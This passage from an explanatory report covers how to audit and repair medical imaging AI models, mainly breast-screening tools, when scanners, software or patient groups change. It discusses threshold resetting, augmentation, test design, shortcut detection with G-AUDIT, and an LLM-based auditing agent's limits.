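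The worst case was prostate MRI. Networks that learned to find tumors on Siemens scans had an average AUC of 0.791 on other Siemens scans but 0.505 on scans from other makes, which is no better than chance. Networks trained on the other makes lost much less on Siemens scans, falling from 0.692 to 0.657, so the loss depended on the direction of the change as well as on the pair of scanners. The scans came from three Dutch hospitals, which may have differed in their patients as well as their equipment, so the scanner may not account for the whole fall. These were also research models, trained on a narrow range of scanners and not adapted to others. A commercial product whose developer used many makes should usually do better. The chest X-ray results show that testing only on a familiar machine can be misleading. Networks trained on one anonymous manufacturer's images had an AUC of 0.917 on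 that manufacturer's images, compared with 0.898 for networks trained and tested on the other manufacturer's. When each group was tested on the other manufacturer's images, the first fell to 0.801 and the second only to 0.880.

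## How does testing robustness differ from improving it?

An audit estimates how well a model performs, for example on a hospital's new scanner, without changing the model. If the model performs badly, the hospital will want to improve its performance, which means changing the model or the way people use it. The same team often does both tasks with the same images.

An auditor takes the model and its threshold as given and estimates a measure of performance, such as sensitivity, for each device within the audit's scope. A developer looks for a different model or threshold that performs better. The auditor produces a report, and the developer produces a new version of the product or new instructions for using it. In the invented clinic, the auditor would report the higher recall rate with the new scanner. Choosing a higher threshold would be an attempt to improve robustness, and the clinic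 would need a further test to learn how well the model performs at that threshold.

An audit succeeds if it exposes a serious failure, even if nobody can repair the model. A developer can make a model far more robust and still leave a clinic unsure whether it is good enough for the clinic's patients. Research on robust training often leaves this question open because it measures how well a training method works across several experimental models, while a hospital needs to know how well the one product it bought works.

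### The usual repairs, and how well they carry over

The most direct way to make a model more robust is to retrain it with images from more machines. Hickman and colleagues compared a breast-density network trained on images from three manufacturers with networks trained on images from one. They estimated a 75% probability that the three-manufacturer network was better overall than the Hologic network, and a 96% probability that it was better than the GE network. It was trained on images from no more women than the others, so its advantage came from the variety of its data rather than the amount. On GE images, however, the GE network was significantly better, and they suggest that a separate model for each manufacturer might be ideal. They did not test the three-manufacturer network on images from a fourth manufacturer, so the experiment does not show how well it would work on them.

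*A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) comes closer to answering that question. The researchers trained models to recognize types of tissue in scans of a phantom (an artificial body) from many CT scanners, repeatedly leaving one scanner out of training and testing on it. Results on the left-out scanner improved as the number of scanners in training rose from one to twelve, but they stayed below the results for scanners used in training. The researchers did not consider this gap significant. However, the test was easier than one on patients would be, because a phantom has no disease and none of the variation between patients.

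Augmentation means altering the training images at random, for example by changing their brightness or blurring them, while keeping the diagnosis the same. The model learns to ignore those changes, and the developer needs no images from the new device. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) compares methods of training models to outline anatomical structures, using six collections of medical images, each with a shift between the training and test images. Ordinary training with the researchers' augmentation beat nnU-Net, a standard program for this task, on four collections. The researchers' more elaborate method had the best average rank. When they trained on only a few examples, the second-best method changed from one collection to the next, so success on one kind of shift does not reliably predict success on another.

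Image harmonization converts images from a new device to resemble those from a familiar one, without changing the model. In *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (2025), researchers trained a program to estimate people's age from brain MRI scans taken at two sites, then tested it on scans from a third. Their harmonization method significantly improved the age estimates at the third site, though it had not been trained on images from that site's scanner either. Age affects much of the brain, however, so a conversion that preserves signs of age could still blur a small lesion.

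Domain adaptation adjusts the model itself to a new device using images from that device, which often don't need diagnoses attached. Because it needs these images, it can't prepare a model for a machine that nobody has installed yet. Hickman and colleagues recommend exploring it for mammography but did not try it.

Resetting the threshold is the simplest repair when the model still ranks cases well, but it requires diagnosed cases from the new device. In St Gallen, separate thresholds for the three machines cut the share of mammograms that the product flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and slightly raised overall sensitivity. Blum and colleagues warn that separate thresholds complicate the technical setup and give radiologists scores that mean different things on different machines. They suggest that a screening program could instead use the same machine at all its sites, which removes the differences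 between makes without changing the model.

A new threshold shouldn't be expected to work on another device, as the software update in Grampian showed. The other repairs are more likely to carry over, but the evidence for them here comes from experiments on models that estimate density or age, recognize tissue, or outline anatomy. None of these experiments shows that a commercial cancer detector will work on a machine its developer has never seen.

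### Why a repair and its test need separate data

Suppose a developer retrains a model in five different ways and tests all five versions on the same 50 cancers. Each version would detect 80% of cancers in the long run, but chance makes some look better than others on these 50. If their errors are independent, the best-looking version will appear to detect about 86% on average. Real versions of one model tend to miss the same cancers, which makes the exaggeration smaller. In general, if $\hat{M}_j$ is the measured performance of version j,

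$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \hat{M}_j\Big] \geq \max_j \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{M}_j\big]$$

The left side is the result the developer can expect to see for the winning version, and the right side is the long-run performance of the best version. The same reasoning applies to thresholds, since every cutoff is a candidate and the developer keeps the one that looks best. Testing on new cases removes the exaggeration because those cases had no influence on the choice.

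In Grampian, the vendor chose thresholds on one set of 16,204 screens, and the researchers tested them on 45,444 others. Few cancer cases were available from the new software by then, so the researchers gave the vendor 35 extra positive cases from a single machine to make the threshold more stable. Taking these cases out of the test set left that machine with an artificially low cancer rate there, about 3 per 1,000 screens compared with 6 or 7 on the others, and the researchers had to exclude it when they compared detection rates. The test screens also came from the same machines and years as the screens used to choose the thresholds, so the test shows how the thresholds work on other women in Grampian but is much weaker evidence of how they would work in another region.

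Blum and colleagues in St Gallen had too few cancers to do this, so they chose the threshold and tested it on the same women. Splitting the 35 cancers on the Philips machine in half would leave 17 or 18 for the test, and each cancer found or missed would change the sensitivity by about 6 percentage points. They resampled their data 10,000 times and got similar results, which helps to show how much chance affects the figures but adds no new women. Since reusing cases tends to make a product look better than it is, their finding that it did poorly on Philips images is more secure than their finding that it did better on the other two machines. Cross-validation is a possible compromise for small samples. In this method, researchers choose a threshold on four fifths of the cases, test it on the remaining fifth, and repeat until every case has been tested once. With so few cancers, the result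 would still be uncertain.

Researchers also need to divide the data by patient. A screening examination normally includes four images, and a model trained on two of them might perform unusually well on the other two. Hickman and colleagues avoided this by keeping each woman's images in only one of their data sets.

Some repairs use test cases without retraining the model, which makes that use easier to overlook. The method in *A Target-Free Harmonization Method for MRI* (2026) adjusts the appearance of images from a new scanner until an existing model performs better on them, as measured on a small number of labeled cases from that scanner. Because those cases helped to choose the repair, a good result on them no longer counts as an audit result.

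### Training on the audit's own disturbances

Reuse can also happen when the training and test sets share no patients. Suppose an audit artificially brightens and blurs a set of images, and the model fails on the brighter ones. The developer adds brighter images to the training set, retrains the model, and asks for the same test again. The score will probably rise, even with new patients, because the model has been trained on this change. Whether it will also work better on a new scanner depends on how that scanner differs from the old one. If the new scanner's software smooths away tiny calcium specks, training on brighter images may not help.

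The audit measures the model's average error over a set T of artificial changes to images, and retraining on T lowers that average. The new device changes images in its own way, g. The lower average is good evidence about the model's error under g only if g resembles the changes in T, and the auditor can't check this without images from the device. This argument is based on how training works, not on experimental results.

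There is some evidence that artificial tests can be informative. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares models that label the contents of street scenes. Their average accuracy on artificially degraded images correlated with their accuracy on images taken in real adverse conditions, with coefficients between 0.78 and 0.86. But that correlation could weaken once developers train on the disturbances used in the test. Street scenes also differ greatly from mammograms. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), which tests a brain-tumor model on artificially degraded MRI scans, describes such tests as a proxy and no substitute for data from patient groups new to the model.

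A re-audit after a repair has to use real images from patients whose data were not used to choose the repair. If the claim is that the model now works on the hospital's current machines, the test should include patients from each machine, even those that had caused no trouble, because retraining can make results worse on those machines. If the developer claims that the model will also work on unfamiliar machines, the test must include at least one device that was used in neither training nor the repair. The auditors can repeat the old artificial disturbances for comparison, but they should add others that the developer did not train on. They also need to test the whole system that the hospital will use, including its new threshold and any harmonization step.

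### An agent that does both

Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, combine testing and repair in a program called ModelAuditor. A user supplies a trained image classifier and a sample of images, then answers questions from a large language model (Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) about where the clinic will use the classifier, what equipment it has and which errors matter most. Two instances of the language model debate which performance measures to use, then which of 22 artificial image changes to apply and how strongly. The program runs the tests on a tenth of the images by default. The language model then writes a report and recommends augmentations for retraining. The whole process takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop and costs about 50 cents.

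Kuhn and Buettner first tried the agent on a top-performing melanoma classifier from a 2020 competition, telling it that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. When the program changed the brightness modestly, sensitivity fell from 0.59 to 0.47. According to the generated report, the classifier would therefore miss every third melanoma. But at a sensitivity of 0.47, it would miss more than half, and it already missed 41% on the unaltered images. Kuhn and Buettner repeat the one-in-three figure in their own text, so human readers overlooked the error too.

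Kuhn and Buettner compared the warning with results on a separate collection from other hospitals, where lighting varied and lesions were often off-center. The classifier's AUC fell by more than 15%. This supports the prediction that it would do worse elsewhere, but the images differed from the training images in several ways, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from lighting. They audited the classifier but did not retrain it.

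The evidence for the repairs comes from other models. In the most demanding test, networks had to use microscope images of tissue to recognize cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Kuhn and Buettner held back all the images from one hospital, whose laboratory prepared its slides differently. They trained four standard network designs without augmentation, then with AutoAugment (a generic recipe developed on everyday photographs), and finally with ModelAuditor's recommendations. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

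| | Familiar data, no augmentation | Held-out hospital, no augmentation | Held-out hospital, AutoAugment | Held-out hospital, ModelAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.0% | 88.5% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| VGG-19 | 98.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Vision transformer | 98.3% | 73.8% | 86.4% | 88.4% |

Kuhn and Buettner summarize their results as recovering 15–25% of the lost performance, but their table shows a larger effect. ResNet-50 lost 11.8 percentage points at the held-out hospital and regained 8.2 of them, or 70%. The other three networks regained between 29% and 61% of their losses. The 15% may be the largest gain in percentage points, which was 14.7, and the 25% may be the largest improvement in a measure of probability error on skin images.

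These gains are measured against training with no augmentation, so a developer who already uses augmentation should expect smaller gains. The tailored recommendations beat AutoAugment by 3.5 points on ResNet-50 but by only 0.04 points on VGG-19. The leads of one or two points on the other networks could be due to chance, because Kuhn and Buettner trained each version only three times.

The results on other kinds of images are mixed. On chest X-rays from a different source, the recommendations raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.05 compared with no augmentation. But they also raised it by 0.02 to 0.04 on images from the training source, so much of the benefit came from a generally better model rather than greater robustness to a change of source. The evidence for tailored augmentation is stronger for skin images, where networks trained on images from Vienna were tested on images from an Australian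 practice. AutoAugment lowered the AUC of three of the four networks, while ModelAuditor's recommendations raised it for all four, by 0.002 to 0.049.

Kuhn and Buettner also had a fresh instance of ModelAuditor, without information from the first audit, examine the retrained vision transformer. It concluded that the network could "perform consistently with different scanning equipment and preparation methods". However, the network's balanced accuracy was 88.4% on real images from the held-out hospital, compared with 98.1% on familiar data. Its performance was much better than before retraining but still not consistent. The fresh instance used the same catalog of artificial changes that had guided the retraining, and only the real hospital's images revealed the remaining gap.

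The main drawback of combining testing and improvement is that the same agent chooses the test, interprets the result and prescribes the repair. The agent has no commercial interest in the result, but a disturbance missing from its catalog is likely to be missing from all three steps. The user's description also affects how hard the test is. In one published debate, one instance proposed fairly strong image compression, but the final selection used milder settings because the user had said that the images would be of roughly the same quality. A user who wrongly expects little to change will therefore get a milder audit. Kuhn and Buettner report that the agent's choice of measures fully matched what experts would choose. But they checked this against guidelines that were also part of the agent's instructions, so the match mostly shows that the agent followed those guidelines.

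ModelAuditor is fast and cheap enough that a developer could run it on every new version of a model and catch obvious weaknesses long before a hospital does. Kuhn and Buettner also propose it as the final audit before deployment, but their own results are evidence against that use. They acknowledge that simulated changes can never cover everything and recommend continued monitoring. Someone other than the developer should choose the test for the final audit, and the test should include real images that neither the agent nor the developer has used.

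### Who can do what after a failure

A developer has the most options for improving the model. According to Liu and colleagues, it can retrain the model with more examples of the cases that caused errors. If it can't get more, it can weight the existing ones more heavily or simulate new ones. It can also move the threshold, narrow the instructions for use, or change how the software prepares images. Regulators may have to review a substantial change before the developer can release it, so a hospital may need a temporary solution.

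A hospital can reset the threshold if the product allows it, but the Grampian researchers thought many screening centers would struggle to choose their own because they lack the data or expertise. The hospital can also standardize its machines' settings or add a processing step before the images reach the model.

Human review is often the easiest safeguard to add, but it has to match the type of error. If the model raises too many false alarms on a new scanner, a radiologist can check the images it flags. If it misses cancers, someone also has to read the images it doesn't flag. Liu and colleagues suggest that a hospital could limit the extra review to groups of patients for whom the model performs less well. A hospital could similarly limit it to images from one machine.

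The hospital can also stop using the model on that machine. Liu and colleagues note that excluding a group only works if staff can identify it before the model processes the images. This is easier for a device than for many patient characteristics, because staff know which machine they used. In St Gallen, radiologists found 115 cancers across all three machines, and Blum and colleagues calculate that the product with device-specific thresholds would have found 111. Without the Philips machine, the order reverses, and the product would have found 84 cancers to the radiologists' 82. This second comparison depends on very few cases and assumes that every recall of a woman with cancer would have led to a diagnosis. The product would also have flagged many more women than the radiologists recalled.

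Excluding a device gives some patients a different service because of where they were examined. Liu and colleagues warn that such restrictions can create a two-tier system if the excluded group receives worse care. If no restriction makes the model safe enough, the hospital has to withdraw it. Liu and colleagues advise weighing the harm of a sudden withdrawal against the harm of continued use. A clinic that relies on the model may not have enough radiologists to work without it the next day.

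## Which shifts should an audit test?

Differences in machine make, software version, radiation dose and patients can all change a breast-screening model's results. Liu and colleagues call the number of factors that could matter to a medical model "near to infinite", but cases with a confirmed diagnosis are scarce. An auditor can measure sensitivity only on cancers, and the St Gallen study included just 130. Splitting those evenly among ten conditions would leave 13 for each, too few for a reliable estimate.

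An audit can test only a few shifts well, and the auditors have to choose them before they see any results. They should record which shifts they left out and why, so that readers don't mistake an untested shift for a harmless one.

### Building a list of candidates

The product's intended use sets the outer limit on which shifts to test. If the vendor's statement covers three makes of machine and the hospital uses the product with a fourth, that use is outside the stated purpose. Liu and colleagues treat such a mismatch as a reason for a targeted analysis of errors. Auditors also need to know what happens after the model gives its result. The scope of one audit, of a program that detects hip fractures on X-rays, included the patient's admission to an orthopedic team and any further imaging. In breast screening, a cancer the model misses does more harm if no radiologist looks at the unflagged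 images.

The auditors then list the devices, software versions, imaging protocols and patient groups that the hospital has now or expects to have before the next audit. The list includes planned changes, such as a new make of machine on order or an extension of screening to younger women. Purchase records are not detailed enough, because machines of the same model can run different processing software. The information stored with each image, which revealed the software update in Grampian, is a better source.

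Auditors can use the same inventory to check their test data. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises comparing the test set with the target population on features such as patient age, scanner and diagnosis. It also advises checking subsets of the test set. For example, the mix of scanners should be the same at every age, though the mix of diagnoses may vary. If most of the dense breasts in a mammography test set were imaged on one machine, the effect of breast density would be hard to separate from the effect of the machine.

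The next step is to compare the hospital's data sources with what the developer discloses about its training data. Liu and colleagues recommend asking for a datasheet, a document that describes how the developer collected, processed and labeled the data and which people are represented in it. Even a rough answer can help. In St Gallen, the vendor's executive named every make in use except Philips as a main source of training images, and Philips was the make with the unusually low scores. A hospital that had made this comparison beforehand would have had good reason to test the Philips machine first.

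Developers often disclose less than this, and published studies do not reliably supply the missing information. ICT&health's *Bias bij medische AI blijft vaak buiten beeld* reports that Shannon Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 of the studies, about 14%, gave both the make-up of at least one demographic group and the product's performance in it. For 135 of the products, the reviewers found just one study. More than 350 experts from 58 countries have contributed to recommendations on bias and data transparency, according to AuntMinnie, but hospitals still depend on what their vendors disclose. If a vendor won't say whether its training data included images from a particular machine, auditors should treat that machine as unfamiliar to the model.

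The last step before ranking is to draw a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first influences the second. A simple diagram for breast screening has two chains:

$$\text{clinic} \to \text{machine} \to \text{image} \leftarrow \text{anatomy} \leftarrow \text{patient}$$

$$\text{image} \to \text{recall} \to \text{biopsy} \to \text{label}$$

Liu and colleagues use such diagrams to decide which information the auditors must collect. Suppose one clinic treats mostly high-risk women and also owns the newest machine. The diagram then needs an arrow from the clinic to the patient, and the auditors need to record the clinic, because an apparent difference between machines could be a difference between patients. The second chain shows a problem with the labels. If a new machine blurs a tumor so much that both the model and the radiologists miss it, nobody recalls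 the woman and no biopsy takes place. The auditors would count her as healthy, and the model's negative result as correct, until the cancer was found later. Testing that machine therefore requires follow-up long enough to find such cancers.

### Ranking the candidates

Liu and colleagues adapt an engineering method, failure modes and effects analysis, to rank possible failures. The auditors follow the process from the patient's appointment to the decision about her care, and at each step they write down what could go wrong (the failure mode) and what would result (the effect). They then score each failure for severity and for occurrence, which is how often they expect it. Some auditors add a score for detection, which is higher if staff are less likely to notice the failure before it does harm. They combine the scores, usually by multiplying them, to get the risk priority number.

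The hip-fracture audit scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant a catastrophic failure that could injure or kill a patient and cause an extreme loss of trust, while 1 meant a minor failure that injured nobody and needed no intervention. An occurrence score of 4 meant a failure that occurred several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. The auditors left out detection because staff could not easily notice most of the failures in their normal work, so nearly all would have received the same detection score and the ranking would not have changed.

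Here is an invented example for a screening program that uses its model on two makes of machine and expects several changes in the coming year.

| Candidate shift | Main concern | Severity | Occurrence | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines from a new manufacturer | Missed cancers | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Software update on the current machines | Unnecessary recalls | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| More women with dense breasts | Missed cancers | 4 | 2 | 8 |
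| Lower radiation dose | Missed cancers | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| New compression paddles | Unnecessary recalls | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| More cancers after a pause in screening | Predicted risks too low | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The new manufacturer ranks first, but that ranking depends on a guess about the software update. The update's severity of 2 assumes that it would raise the model's scores, as it did in Grampian. Another product's scores might fall, in which case the update would cause missed cancers and its severity would rise to 4. Its occurrence might drop to 3, because few of the women screened have cancer, and this would tie it with the new manufacturer at 12. Settling this requires running the model on images from the updated machines. The dense-breast score is also a guess, since it depends on how many younger women accept the invitation. If the true occurrence were 3, that shift would also reach 12.

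Auditors can deal with this by giving each uncertain score a range. In the example, the top three candidates could each reach 12, so the audit should include all three, and their order matters little. Some programs would also benefit from scoring how hard each failure is to detect. Staff would probably notice a sudden rise in recalls within weeks, but might not discover missed cancers for a year or more, so missed cancers would rank higher.

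Multiplying the scores also has a drawback, because a severe shift and a mild one can get the same result. The lower radiation dose and the new paddles both have a risk priority number of 4, although one could lead to a woman's death and the other would mostly cause extra appointments. A sensible rule is to review every candidate with a severity of 4 individually, whatever its risk priority number.

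Liu and colleagues warn that the number ranks risks and does not measure safety. It shows which risks to address first and provides a baseline for the next audit. They also caution that failure modes and effects analysis can be incomplete and hard to reproduce. Two teams may well score the same program differently, and a team cannot score a failure that none of its members has thought of.

### Choosing realistic ranges

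"Lower radiation dose" is too vague to test. The auditors have to choose specific doses, and the best guide is the variation in real use. For Siemens machines in Britain, an audit could reasonably test 80% and 150% of the standard dose, the two ends of the range in use there. A test at 20% would show that the model fails on images no hospital would produce. For a software update, the realistic versions to test are the one the hospital runs now and the one it will install next.

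*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes a common research approach in which the tester searches for harmful changes within a fixed mathematical distance of the original image. This limit makes it possible to prove certain guarantees, but the altered images may not resemble anything a scanner would produce. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of tests on medical language models, raises a similar concern that test data do not always match routine clinical data in structure and completeness.

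A model can't be expected to work on every image. Xian and colleagues suggest letting a program that writes reports on MRI scans refuse images whose quality is too low. Auditors should decide in advance when refusal is the correct answer. Otherwise a model could improve its results by refusing difficult images, or be marked down for refusing unusable ones.

### Testing shifts in combination

Shifts can also interact. A model may perform well on images from a new machine and on dense breasts, but fail on dense breasts imaged by the new machine. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Three machines, three density groups, two software versions and two imaging protocols make 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. Spreading 360 cancers evenly across them would leave only ten in each.

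Software engineers often face the same problem and use pairwise coverage, which means choosing tests so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. This example has 37 such pairs, including "machine A with dense breasts" and "new software with reduced dose", and nine cells are enough to cover them all.

| Cell | Machine | Breast density | Software | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Low | Old | Standard |
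| 2 | A | Medium | New | Standard |
| 3 | A | High | Old | Reduced dose |
| 4 | B | Low | New | Reduced dose |
| 5 | B | Medium | New | Standard |
| 6 | B | High | Old | Standard |
| 7 | C | Low | New | Reduced dose |
| 8 | C | Medium | Old | Reduced dose |
| 9 | C | High | New | Standard |

The audit needs at least nine cells, one for each combination of the three machines and three density groups. Collecting 360 cancers, split evenly, would give 40 in each cell.

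Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, because the nine cells include only 9 of the 18 possible combinations of machine, density and software. Suppose the new software smooths images in a way that hides calcium specks, but only in dense breasts imaged on machine A. Cell 3 has dense breasts on machine A but uses the old software. Cell 2 has the new software on machine A but breasts of medium density. The model would do well in both, and the auditors would miss the problem.

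A bad result is also hard to interpret. If the model does poorly in cell 3, the auditors would need further tests to tell whether the cause is the machine, the breast density, the reduced dose or some mixture of them. A software test usually passes or fails on one run, but each cell here needs enough patients to estimate a rate, so even nine cells may be too many for a small program. Some cells may not exist, for instance if machine C cannot run the new software.

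The method is most useful when every cell costs money, as when staff have to scan a phantom under each set of conditions or find and label new cases. A hospital that already has labeled cases from all 36 cells should use all of them to estimate results for each machine and each important pair. If two shifts rank high in severity, such as the new manufacturer and dense breasts, the auditors can add more cases that combine them.

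### Finding shortcuts in a data set

Everything so far depends on people thinking of the right shifts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that instead searches a data set for attributes a model could use as shortcuts. *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (ICT&health, 2026), which reports the study's publication in *npj Digital Medicine*, gives an example with skin photographs from two clinics. One clinic treated mostly patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general practice. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer.

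G-AUDIT needs the images, the diagnoses and a table of recorded attributes, such as age, clinic and camera. For each attribute it calculates two quantities. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

$$\text{utility} = I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here A is the attribute, Y is the diagnosis, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Utility is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust it for chance. Before that adjustment, the machine's utility is 0.53 in the invented collection of 200 women, where machine A supplied 90 of the 100 cancers and 10 of the 100 healthy cases. It would be about 0.05 if machine A had supplied 63 of the cancers and 37 of the healthy cases.

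Detectability measures how well a network can recognize the attribute from the image. G-AUDIT uses cross-validation to get a prediction for every image from a network that did not train on it, then calculates how much information the predictions give about the true values. If cancer patients tend to be older, a network could partly guess age by recognizing cancer, so G-AUDIT trains separate networks for each diagnosis when the disease influences how the image looks. When the label depends on the data instead, separating the cases could create false associations, so G-AUDIT keeps them together.

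An attribute with high utility and high detectability is a potential shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues tested the method on the task of distinguishing malignant from benign skin lesions. They used a public collection of 25,331 images, leaving out those with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
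| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes at the top have no medical meaning, but they can reveal which camera or clinic produced an image. The networks could detect the original height and width even though the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. An auditor who looked only at age, sex and skin color would have missed the largest risks in this collection. The researchers also found that, in two of three tasks using hospital notes, the medical specialty revealed more about the label than the patient's race or sex did.

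To estimate how much accuracy a model could lose from a utility as small as 0.05, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, easily visible mark to the images and varied how strongly it was associated with cancer. For each strength, they trained a model and tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility matched that of the year and image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because a real camera is harder to recognize than a deliberate mark, and its association with a diagnosis rarely reverses so completely. But it shows that a weak association in the training data can cause serious errors.

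The method has several limits for someone auditing a finished product. Hospitals seldom have the vendor's training data, but they can run G-AUDIT on their own test data, where a high-risk attribute means that good results might partly reflect a shortcut. G-AUDIT examines only the data, so it cannot show that the product uses the shortcut. It can rank only recorded attributes, so it would miss a ruler that nobody recorded. An expert also has to judge the results, since a genuine sign of disease would have high utility and detectability too.

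G-AUDIT's most important limit for device audits is that a shift can be dangerous without being a shortcut. If a machine supplies the same proportion of cancers as every other machine, its utility is zero, however much it changes the model's scores. The software update in Grampian presumably had nothing to do with which women had cancer, yet it roughly tripled the recall rate. G-AUDIT can add candidates to the list of shifts to test, but a low rank is no reason to remove a machine from that list.

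Evidence on how reliably such methods find shortcuts comes mostly from experiments with known answers. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced the forerunner of G-AUDIT, reports that the method identified almost invisible artificial marks in tests with hundreds of trained models. *ShortKit-ML* compares 12 detection methods that work on a model's internal representation. Three of them detected a shortcut in artificial data that contained none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false alarms, but only five methods detected a weak shortcut that the researchers had inserted, so the same rule would have missed it. An auditor who requires methods to agree will therefore get fewer false alarms but may miss weak shortcuts.

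### Searching for the worst subgroup

Another approach is to start with the model's errors and search systematically for a group of patients for whom the model works badly, which a good overall result can hide. This requires the model's outputs on a test set, the true diagnoses and the recorded attributes of each case.

The auditors first set aside part of the test set, keeping all images of a patient together. In the rest, they form groups from single attributes, such as "machine B", and from pairs, such as "machine B and dense breasts", and drop any group with too few cases. They calculate sensitivity and specificity for each remaining group and rank the groups. Then, without changing the definition of the worst group, they measure the model's performance on the set-aside cases that fit it.

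The images a model gets wrong may share a feature that nobody recorded. A program can cluster the images by their appearance or by the model's internal representation of them, and the auditors can search for clusters with many errors. A radiologist then looks at the worst cluster and tries to name what its images share. Liu and colleagues propose a manual version called exploratory error analysis. Experts can follow it up by labeling the whole test set for any feature that seems common among the errors, which is how the hip-fracture auditors discovered that the model performed poorly on abnormal bones. Such labeling takes time, and Liu and colleagues suggest using the risk priority number to choose which features to label.

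The main difficulty is that some groups will look bad by chance. Ten attributes with three values each produce 30 single groups and 405 pairs. Suppose the model's true sensitivity is 85% in each of 20 separate groups, and each group contains 20 cancers. The probability that at least one group shows a measured sensitivity of 70% or lower is about 75%. The cases set aside at the start protect against this error, but they leave fewer for the search, and in breast screening there may be too few cancers to divide between the two.

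The group on which the model performs worst also depends on the measure. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for a model that detects diabetic eye disease, tested on ten collections of retinal photographs. The lowest AUC, 0.889, came from a study of Malay adults in Singapore, while the lowest sensitivity, 91.8%, came from a Mexican collection. Specificity ranged from 73.3% to 92.2%. Auditors should therefore choose the measure before searching for the worst group, based on which error does more harm. Even then, the search shows only where the model fails. The cause could be the cameras, the patients or the people who graded the images.

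A search also cannot find a group that is absent from the test set. It may reveal that the model performs poorly on images of dense breasts from the hospital's current machines, but it cannot reveal problems with a machine that arrives next year. The auditors still need the list of planned changes to anticipate those.

### Tailored tests or a standard set?

This procedure produces a different audit for each hospital. Xian and colleagues argue for this kind of tailoring, although they write about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. They examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that 31.4% had no robustness tests. For another third, the evidence of robustness was consistent performance across several data sets. They consider this evidence weak because the relationships between the data sets are usually unknown. Only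 9.8% had been tested on data from external sites.

Xian and colleagues propose a robustness specification, a list of the conditions most important for a particular task. Each entry should name what might degrade the data and which aspect of performance the model must maintain when that happens. Their example for an MRI reporting program includes scans from the four largest scanner vendors, variations in contrast and resolution, and common imaging artifacts. They prefer this approach to tests based only on a causal diagram, because a diagram is not readily available for every task, and to tests of every mathematically possible disturbance, because many would never occur. Their published example is not yet an audit plan, because it does not state how many cases to test or what result would count as a failure.

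Others apply the same tests to every model. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 40 kinds of image disturbance across eight types of medical imaging. On questions about disturbed images, the specialized medical models' performance fell by less than 20%, while that of Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 54%. A buyer could not make that comparison if each developer had chosen its own disturbances.

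Pathology has gone further in using real differences between hospitals. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a robustness index based on a model's internal representation. For each tissue image, the index uses the 50 images that the model represents as most similar. An index above 1 means that these neighbors reflect the type of cancer more strongly than the medical center. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that only one of ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1. In a later comparison, 20 models scored from 0.463 to 0.877. None was fully robust, and models trained on more data tended to score higher, a pattern that can be seen only by running the same test on many models. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), the current version of the benchmark, PathoROB, covers 34 medical centers. That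 is far more than a single hospital could assemble.

A standard score can still mislead a hospital. Suppose product 1 loses 2 points of accuracy under each of 39 disturbances and 30 points under one more, while product 2 loses 4 points under each of the 40. Product 1 loses less on average, 2.7 points against 4, but product 2 is the safer choice if the one severe disturbance resembles the hospital's own scanner. The pathology index is also limited for this purpose because it describes how the model represents images and does not measure how many cancers a finished product will miss.

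Tailoring a test has risks. Whoever writes the specification can make the test easy, deliberately or not. For example, the automated agent ModelAuditor selected milder disturbances after its user predicted that image quality would hardly change. If two hospitals use different specifications, their results cannot show which product is better. A small hospital may also have too few cases for a tailored test. Where local data are missing, Walston and colleagues recommend additional testing on standardized benchmark data.

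The two positions are compatible in practice. Xian and colleagues want to build on existing tests and call for specifications that the research community endorses, so a test tailored to mammography could become a standard for mammography. Health products in general still lack settled benchmarks for basic questions of quality, according to Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026) in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, which is mainly about generative products. Until such benchmarks exist, a reasonable audit would combine a small shared set of tests, reported separately for each device and condition, with tests of the shifts that rank highest at the hospital itself. A buyer could use the shared results to compare products, but the local results should count for more in decisions about the hospital's own machines.

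## How can an audit isolate the effect of the device?

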